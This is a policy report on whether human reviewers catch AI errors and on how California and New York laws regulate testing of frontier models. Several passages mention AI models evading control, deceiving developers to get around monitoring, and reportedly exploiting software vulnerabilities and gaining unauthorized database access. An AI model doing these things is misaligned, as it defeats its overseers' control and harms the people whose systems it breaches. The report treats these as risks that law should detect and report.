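Officials in New York, California and Colorado wrote their rules assuming that a trained reviewer with enough authority will notice when software is wrong. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. Doctors often follow bad advice from a machine, even after training, and people usually make the results worse when they work with an AI system that is better at the task than they are. But in a field trial in child protection, workers who could consult an algorithm and were free to ignore it protected children better than workers without one.

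### Doctors who got wrong advice

In a 2023 trial by Wang and colleagues, 40 clinicians examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of their mistakes with AI assistance. Bauer cites the result as the kind of failure that Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses but cannot prevent.

The percentage is easy to misread because the clinicians made few mistakes with the AI's help. Their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, leaving 290 mistakes in 8,000 assisted diagnoses. In 132 of those, a clinician who had diagnosed the scan correctly alone got it wrong after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. Seeing the AI's diagnosis led clinicians to correct their own mistakes 833 times. A better measure of oversight is how often clinicians went along with the AI when it was wrong about a scan they could diagnose correctly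 alone. They did so in about a quarter of those cases. The researchers had warned them not to rely on the AI completely, and in interviews afterward, the clinicians denied that it had misled them.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when given wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Because there was no real product, the experiment measures how people respond to advice they attribute to AI, but cannot show how often a working system would mislead them.

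Training is the usual remedy for automation bias, and Washington's policy for state agencies requires employees to take training that covers it. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's normal recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

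The physicians who received sound AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the flawed-advice group. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better on their own. But it suggests that a training requirement alone will not produce reviewers who catch errors.

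### A bail judge and child protection teams

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment estimates the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed a trial in which the judge saw this recommendation in a random half of 1,891 cases.

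The judge's decisions differed from the system's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not make the decisions more accurate. But the system would probably have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The data are interim, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method.

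Child protection workers benefited more from their algorithm. In Grimon and Mills (2025), *Better Together?*, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal to foster care. The teams didn't have to consult the score and kept full control of the decision, but they looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

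The trial had a sample of 4,681. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. They also did not simply follow the score, since investigations of high-scoring children did not increase.

The workers had information that the algorithm did not use, especially what the caller had just reported. It used only past records, which the workers could already see but had little time to search. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score gave the workers time to discuss what had changed in the family. The gains were greatest in complex cases.

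Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score also did better than the algorithm would have alone. This estimate is less certain than their main result because they could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide any cases by itself.

Neither trial tested the job that Colorado's law creates, which is to reconsider a decision after someone complains. The judge and the social workers made the original decisions with a score available to them. A reviewer who starts from a rejection may find it harder to think independently.

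### Results across hundreds of experiments

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The findings closely match those of their 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, which mostly involved older kinds of AI.

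Both analyses use Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. A value of 0.5 is conventionally considered medium. The table includes a breakdown of the 2024 results from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

| Performance of person and AI together | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
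| Same comparison, where the person was better | +0.46 | – |
| Same comparison, where the AI was better | −0.54 | – |

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. At those rates, an agency whose employees now decide alone would gain 14 percentage points of accuracy by adding the AI, while an agency that now relies on the AI alone would lose four by adding human review. Human review can also matter for reasons other than accuracy, since someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person.

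The averages cover very different tasks, and only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include a measurement of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the child protection trial and suggests that a fraud investigator should spend her time on what the software cannot do, such as phoning an employer, instead of repeating its analysis of the same records.

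### A worked example with 10,000 cases

To illustrate how much work review takes and how much it can achieve, suppose an agency runs fraud-detection software on 10,000 benefit claims, of which 500 are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent claims | Innocent claims | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 500 | 9,500 | |
| Software flags | 450 | 950 | 68% |
| Reviewers clear | 45 | 380 | |
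| Flags that remain | 405 | 570 | 58% |

The software correctly classifies 90% of fraudulent claims and 90% of innocent ones. But most of its 1,400 flags are wrong, because there are 19 innocent claims for every fraudulent one.

The reviewers clear 40% of the innocent people and only 10% of the guilty, so they are not rubber-stamping and can tell the two groups apart to some extent. Even so, 570 of the 975 people the agency goes on to accuse are innocent. To cut that share to 10% without letting more fraud through, the reviewers would have to clear 905 of the 950 innocent people, or 95%.

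At half an hour per flag, the review takes 700 staff hours, or about four months for one full-time employee. At five minutes it takes 117 hours, but the reviewers would probably catch fewer mistakes. At the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged, it takes 28 minutes.

Now suppose that the agency tests the software on old cases before launch, finds a bad rule and halves the number of false flags. That would spare 475 innocent people, compared with the 380 whom the reviewers cleared, without letting any additional fraud through. Testing does not replace review, because 51% of the remaining flags would still be wrong. If the same reviewers then checked those flags, that share would fall to 41%, and the work would take 463 hours instead of the 700 needed without testing.

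### Why fast and capable systems are harder to check

Software can produce 1,400 flags in minutes, but people still need just as long to review them properly. If the agency doubles the number of claims it screens and hires no more reviewers, they have 15 minutes for each flag instead of 30. Faster software therefore tends to weaken review unless the budget for reviewers grows with it.

Accuracy creates a different problem, because people learn to stop looking for mistakes after long runs of correct output. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each flag sees 16 a day. In the example, about 11 of those are wrong, so she has good reason to stay suspicious. If only one flag in 100 were wrong, she would see a mistake about once every six working days. Bauer writes that the ability to override a system "decays precisely when the system is good." In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua that *Faster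 AI, Uneven Frontier* cites, recruiters with a better AI system read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

Effort alone may not solve this. When an AI is usually right, a reviewer who disagrees with it is often wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of ways to help human judges, concludes that it is hard to assist people who know that an AI system is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." Generative models may make this harder because their writing is fluent and sounds confident, though *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

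More accurate software is still better, even if reviewers miss its mistakes. If one flag in 100 were wrong and the reviewers missed every mistake, the agency would falsely accuse 14 people out of 1,400, compared with 570 in the example. But the reviewers would then add cost and very little protection, so those 14 people would need another safeguard, such as a good appeals process.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

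Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents. One was Washington's 2020 law on facial recognition, which lets agencies use the technology for high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review."

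His argument has three steps:

1. Most evidence suggests that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. They defer to wrong output, and when they do override it, they often make the decision worse.
2. Officials and the public nevertheless feel safer when a person is involved, so agencies adopt flawed systems that they might otherwise have rejected.
3. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the decision, not on the managers who chose the system or the company that built it.

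Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that the court could not treat the score as useful and also rely on its having no effect, because a score can improve sentences only by influencing them.

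Green would require agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. They could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. If officials trust a system so little that they expect staff to override it often, he says, they should improve it or stop using it.

Part of his critique is now out of date. None of the policies he examined defined meaningful oversight, but New York, California and Colorado have since written definitions. The results of newer trials are also somewhat more favorable to human judgment, since the Wisconsin judge and the child protection workers probably both did better than their algorithms would have alone.

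The second step of his argument is still persuasive, particularly for rules that drop other protections when a human reviews the decision. Washington's HB 2157 would have worked this way, and California's rules on automated decisions will. The argument applies less to New York's original act, because it required an agency to test the system as well as review its decisions.

### What state AI reports leave out

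State task forces have paid only partial attention to this research. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from 18 state AI committees, including the Washington task force's first report, with 65 documents in a database of research on AI risks.

The states recognized that people rely too much on AI. This risk appeared in 27% of their reports and 32% of the research documents. The loss of human agency and autonomy, in which people can no longer make their own decisions, appeared in 33% of the research documents but only 5% of the state reports (one of 18).

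The comparison counts mentions, not the quality of the discussion. It is somewhat lopsided because the research documents were all about classifying risks, and it predates most of the Washington task force's recommendations.

The committees' advice on oversight was vague. Georgia's committee encouraged both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop systems, and Oregon's wanted a framework for deciding which uses need a human in the loop. Washington's report repeated the statute's wording. Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that many of the recommendations were not specific enough to put into practice. An agency that followed them would not learn how many cases one reviewer can handle, or how to check whether reviewers catch mistakes.

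### Ways to make review work better

Researchers more optimistic than Green have tested or proposed several improvements, including a better interface. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light color showing how far to trust the advice on each case. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half.

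That gain is useful, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The ratings came from three other AI models, so the warning could fail when those models make the same mistake as the first model.

Explanations are a more common feature, and Colorado requires reviewers to know the main factors behind an output. The evidence on them is mixed. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong answers more. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) may have found the reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten of those papers included experiments in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people got both explanations and this feedback, they and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g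 = 0.30), but with explanations and no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31).

The first of those estimates is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and none of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback. Still, the finding matters for government agencies, where reviewers rarely learn whether they were right. An employee who wrongly upholds a fraud finding may hear about it only if the accused person appeals, and one who clears a real fraudster may never find out. Agencies could provide some feedback by including past cases with known answers in reviewers' training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training on cases the system is known to have got wrong, and says that overriding the system should never hurt an employee's career.

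Selective review directs people's effort to the cases where they are most likely to help. In the knee study, Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead, leaving clinicians to decide for themselves. This would have prevented 41.7% of the errors from automation bias and lost 3.2% of the AI's useful corrections, but total mistakes would have fallen by only 8.6%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation study, found that hiding weak predictions helped when the person was better than the AI but not when the AI was better.

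State law limits how much an agency or insurer can focus human review on difficult cases. Washington's insurance law requires a clinician to make any decision to deny care as not medically necessary, so an insurer could give difficult cases more time but could not skip clinician review of the easy ones.

A reversal rate near zero is a warning sign, as with insurance denials. European and British data protection authorities have advised treating a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But a high reversal rate proves little, since reviewers in the worked example reverse 425 of 1,400 flags (30%) and most of the remaining accusations are still false.

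A reversal rate is informative only when the right answers are known. An agency could get these from blind second reviews, as an insurance regulator could, or by adding cases with known answers to the normal workload. It could then calculate separately how many of the software's mistakes each reviewer catches and how many correct results each one wrongly changes. The results may differ a lot among reviewers, since *Man and machine* (2026) reports that a subset of judges outperform algorithmic recommendations.

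This works for questions with a factual answer, such as whether a claimant earned wages in March. It is much harder for hiring, where people disagree about what a fair decision is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that without an agreed correct outcome, it is difficult to establish that automation bias influenced a reviewer at all. An agency would also have to repeat the measurement, because reviewers' habits change. According to a 2018 study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Kentucky judges at first adjusted to a new risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

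## California and New York laws on testing frontier models

No one reviews each answer a chatbot gives, so protection against catastrophic misuse depends mostly on what the developer does before release. Legislators in California and New York each passed a bill that would have prohibited the release of a frontier model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed that state's bill. New York's governor signed the other, but the state then replaced its prohibition with disclosure rules.

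California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are now very similar. Both require the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, follow those published methods, and summarize the results when they release a model, but neither sets a test that a model must pass.

### The safety protocol and tests in SB 1047

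The first bill was SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. The California Legislature passed it in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as expensive modifications of those models.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms," including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

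A developer's duties would have come in this order:

1. Before training, protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure.
2. Before using or releasing the model, assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.
3. Refrain from using or releasing it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
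4. Within 30 days of first using or releasing it, send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, with a description of the testing.
5. Every year, reassess the safeguards and hire an outside auditor.

The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Washington's clause does not require a record of the testing.

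SB 1047 would have required a developer's testing procedure to cover what other people might later do to the model. A model may refuse to help with a weapon when it leaves the company, but someone who obtains its weights can train it to stop refusing, so testing only the original version would not have been enough.

The duties in the second and third steps applied before a company used a model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. It could not have let its programmers use a new model for ordinary work until it had assessed the risks. Washington's clause would not cover that period.

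SB 1047 set no numerical pass mark. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how rigorously it investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of developers of similar models. A company could therefore have broken the law without failing any particular test, for example by testing much less thoroughly than its competitors. But if all the leading companies tested poorly, the comparison would have made each of them look reasonable.

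### Shutdown, audits and penalties

A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. The protocol had to describe when the developer would carry one out. The developer also had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company might depend on the model.

The shutdown requirement did not cover copies running on other people's computers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reassured open-source programmers that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch." This limit was sensible because a developer has no practical way to switch off a copy it doesn't control. But it made the assessment before release much more important for models whose weights anyone could download.

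From January 2026, an outside auditor would have examined each developer annually. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, who would have had to follow state regulations and could have seen unredacted documents. The public would have received a redacted report, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one.

In these audits, the auditor had to check whether the company complied with the law, including whether it had run the tests in its protocol, but did not have to test the model. The audit also did not have to happen before a release. If a company had its audit each January and released a model in February, almost a year could pass before an auditor looked at how it had tested that model.

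The maximum penalties would have depended on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If the computing power cost $1 billion, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a company to stop, which would matter more than a fine if the model were about to cause a disaster.

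### Newsom's veto and the replies

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, but in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted."

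Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom was in effect claiming to veto the bill because it did not go far enough, and doubted that this was the real reason.

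Newsom was right that computing power is only a rough measure of danger, since a small model trained on biological data could be more useful to someone making a pathogen than a much larger chatbot. That is a reason to add rules for such small models, but vetoing SB 1047 left large models without any. A year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the same kind of threshold.

The second objection was that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. These criteria are close to the European meaning of "high-risk," but they fit SB 1047 badly. The developer would have assessed the model as a whole, because a general-purpose model that one customer uses to summarize emails can help another plan a cyberattack.

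Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. But in its later analysis of SB 53, the Assembly committee recognized that waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared." The committee had already defended SB 1047 as modest, writing that the bill created no licensing system and prohibited the use of a model only in extreme cases. It called this "the bare minimum" Californians should expect of the industry.

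Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The governor asked the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts to help the state work out a different approach.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which recommended an approach of "trust but verify." Companies know the most about their models, so the state would let them design their own safeguards but would also find ways to check their claims. The following month, Wiener expanded a pending bill, SB 53, to require disclosure from the largest developers. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the changes as building on the experts' recommendations.

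Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the bill. Unlike SB 1047, it has no release ban, shutdown requirement or compulsory audit.

California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AI law database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and report on their risk assessments.

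A startup with plenty of investment but little revenue could train a very capable model and stay in the lower tier. It would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents, and it would be barred from lying about catastrophic risks. But the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. SB 1047 would have covered the startup fully, because its coverage depended on the model's cost rather than the company's revenue.

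### What SB 53 requires on testing

SB 53 never directly orders a company to run a particular test. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, four of which bear directly on testing:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses them;
- the safeguards it applies as a result;
- how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
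- its use of third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The law therefore does not require developers to test for bias, or for the kind of errors that led Michigan's software to accuse innocent people of fraud.

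The company chooses the thresholds, the tests and what happens when a model crosses a threshold. It must then comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. No state official could enforce the voluntary promises of 2023 in this way. This approach also rewards vague writing, because a promise to "consider" a model's score is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise not to release a model above a certain score.

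Developers can also change their frameworks, but they have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer could therefore relax a threshold, release a model a week later and only then publish the change. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day of release, so outsiders might notice that the results did not fit the published threshold.

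That summary is part of a transparency report, which the company must publish "before, or concurrently with" the release. The state does not approve the report or require a waiting period in which an independent expert could question the results. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

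### Outside evaluators and internal use

SB 53 requires companies to disclose their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. The framework must describe the company's approach to using them, and the transparency report must summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved." If no outsider tested a model, the company can meet the reporting requirement by saying so. Neither SB 53 nor Washington's clause specifies who counts as a third party, who chooses the evaluators or what access they get.

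The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the lack of a strong requirement for outside verification to be SB 53's main weakness. Without such a requirement, the group argues, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the California experts' warning that "transparency alone is insufficient." The experts had pointed to the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding of its products despite the evidence.

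Outsiders can easily see that a company published no framework, but judging the quality of its tests is much harder. The company may have tested a weaker version of the model, or given up after a few attempts to get dangerous answers out of it. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest developer with a poor test could therefore publish a reassuring result without breaking that rule.

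Employees may be the best source of evidence about testing. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who work on serious risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal channel. An employee who knows that a published test was superficial can therefore report it, though the company's framework may not have promised a more thorough one.

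SB 53 goes further on internal use than Washington's clause does. The framework must cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades the people and software overseeing it. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential, so the public learns about internal use mainly from the framework.

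A company must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which the statute defines as making the model available to a third party. The company can therefore use a new model internally for months before it has to publish any results for that model.

### The RAISE Act as passed and as amended

New York's bill was initially much closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to publish a safety and security protocol with a detailed testing procedure, keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. The developer could not deploy the model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm."

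"Deploy" included using a model, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance, so the prohibition applied to much internal use as well as to public release. It did not require outside testers or auditors, although earlier drafts had included audits.

The RAISE Act as passed partly addressed Newsom's worry about small models by covering some made through distillation, in which developers use a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The act covered these smaller models if their training cost more than $5 million in computing, even if it used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

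A sponsor of the act argued in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that when one company skips safety steps and reaches the market first, its competitors come under pressure to do the same. A legal minimum would let a cautious company delay a release without falling behind a careless one. This is a good argument for a common testing standard, but it applies less well to a law under which each company writes its own.

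Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature to amend it, much as she had with the LOADinG Act a year earlier. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

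Hochul had a point about "unreasonable risk." Courts apply similar standards in negligence cases, but they can draw on long experience with products such as cars and medicines. No court had decided how likely a model must be to help with a bioweapon before releasing it becomes unreasonable. The state could have had a regulator define the standard or protected companies that passed specified tests. Instead, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with text largely taken from California's law.

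New York kept the law but removed the prohibition, the separate duties to keep repeatable test records and put safeguards in place, and the rule on distilled models. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI had defended the since-removed duty to prevent unreasonable risks, warning that if such laws failed, the likely result was "worse law or no law at all."

The table compares the four texts. The "main duties" are those on safety protocols or frameworks and risk assessment.

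| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or costly modifications | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
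| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

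New York's amended version is still somewhat stricter than California's law. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, so a general statement of principles is less likely to be enough. The developer also needs approval from a new office in the Department of Financial Services to report on internal use less often than every three months. But the final act has no protections for whistleblowers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, so New York may find it harder to learn about bad tests from employees.

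The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly companion to the amending bill, sets out the new office's powers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years and pay the office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. It can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, which could eventually give the public more information about tests. The text mentions no power to set a passing score or delay a release.

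### A model with worrying test results

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue spends $300 million on computing power to train a model, using more than 10^26 operations. Two weeks before launch, its staff find that the model gives expert-level help with several steps in making a dangerous virus. They add a filter that blocks 95% of such requests in their tests, and the company wants to launch on time.

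Under SB 1047, the company would have had to decide whether the remaining 5% left an unreasonable risk. It would probably have considered how much the answers helped beyond what was already public, and whether a user could get past the filter by asking repeatedly. If it launched anyway, the attorney general could have sued to stop it. If the launch imminently threatened public safety, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $30 million.

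Much the same question would have arisen under the RAISE Act as passed. The maximum penalty for a first violation was $10 million, and the attorney general could also have sought a court order.

Under SB 53, whether the company can legally launch depends on what it promised in its framework. If it promised not to release such a model unless the filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, the launch breaks the law and the company risks a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.05% of its revenue. If it promised only that executives would review the results, it can launch once they have done so. Either way, the company has to summarize the results by the day of release. The outcome is the same under the amended RAISE Act, although the detail that law requires might make such a loose framework harder to defend.

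Publication could still change the company's decision. Customers, journalists and insurers would learn that the model had produced dangerous answers. The results could also become evidence in a lawsuit if someone used the model to cause harm, because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact. But these pressures work best when the summary is informative. A summary such as "We identified elevated biological risk and applied mitigations" would give readers very little information about the 5% of requests that got through.

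### The first year of SB 53

The most detailed study of how to carry out SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It describes the law as a way out of a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. The disclosures the law requires are meant to produce the evidence for better rules later.

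Singer and colleagues write that by November 2026, AI models had already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious as the models improve.

SB 53 may not bring all of these incidents to the state's attention. A developer has to report one only if it falls into one of four categories:

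1. unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

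If a model broke into a company's database and copied customer records, its developer would probably not have to report it under SB 53, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. The theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable only once someone gets hurt. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act defined incidents more broadly, including stolen weights, failed controls and unrequested actions by a model if these demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

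They also want the state to strengthen the organizations and methods for evaluating models, and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Other basic questions are still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The answers will largely determine whether people outside a company can interpret the tests its framework describes and compare them with another developer's.

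The statute does little to support the "verify" half of the approach. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives the summaries on internal use, but SB 53 does not authorize it to examine a model or repeat a company's tests. Singer and colleagues nevertheless call the law "a critical first step." Some of them have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Michael Chen to the Office of Emergency Services.

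The influence of California's law on other states is clearer than its effect on testing. New York copied most of its text, and Illinois added a requirement for outside audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments through June 2026, the think tank CSIS sees a rough consensus forming across US states and other countries but finds that they still disagree on key definitions and on whom the rules should cover.

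Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually to the legislature and governor on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. These reports will allow a fuller account of SB 53's first year, but they will contain only anonymized totals and summaries. Individual incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so researchers will have trouble checking whether a model that caused an incident had done well in its published tests.

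The state's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Some legislators already want to go further with AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *RTFB* that it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place."

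## Outside audits ordered by law and testing rewarded by law

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act let the developers of frontier models decide whether outsiders examine their work. In July 2026 Illinois ordered the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Texas, California and Connecticut instead offer companies a legal advantage if they voluntarily test their systems or hire an outsider.

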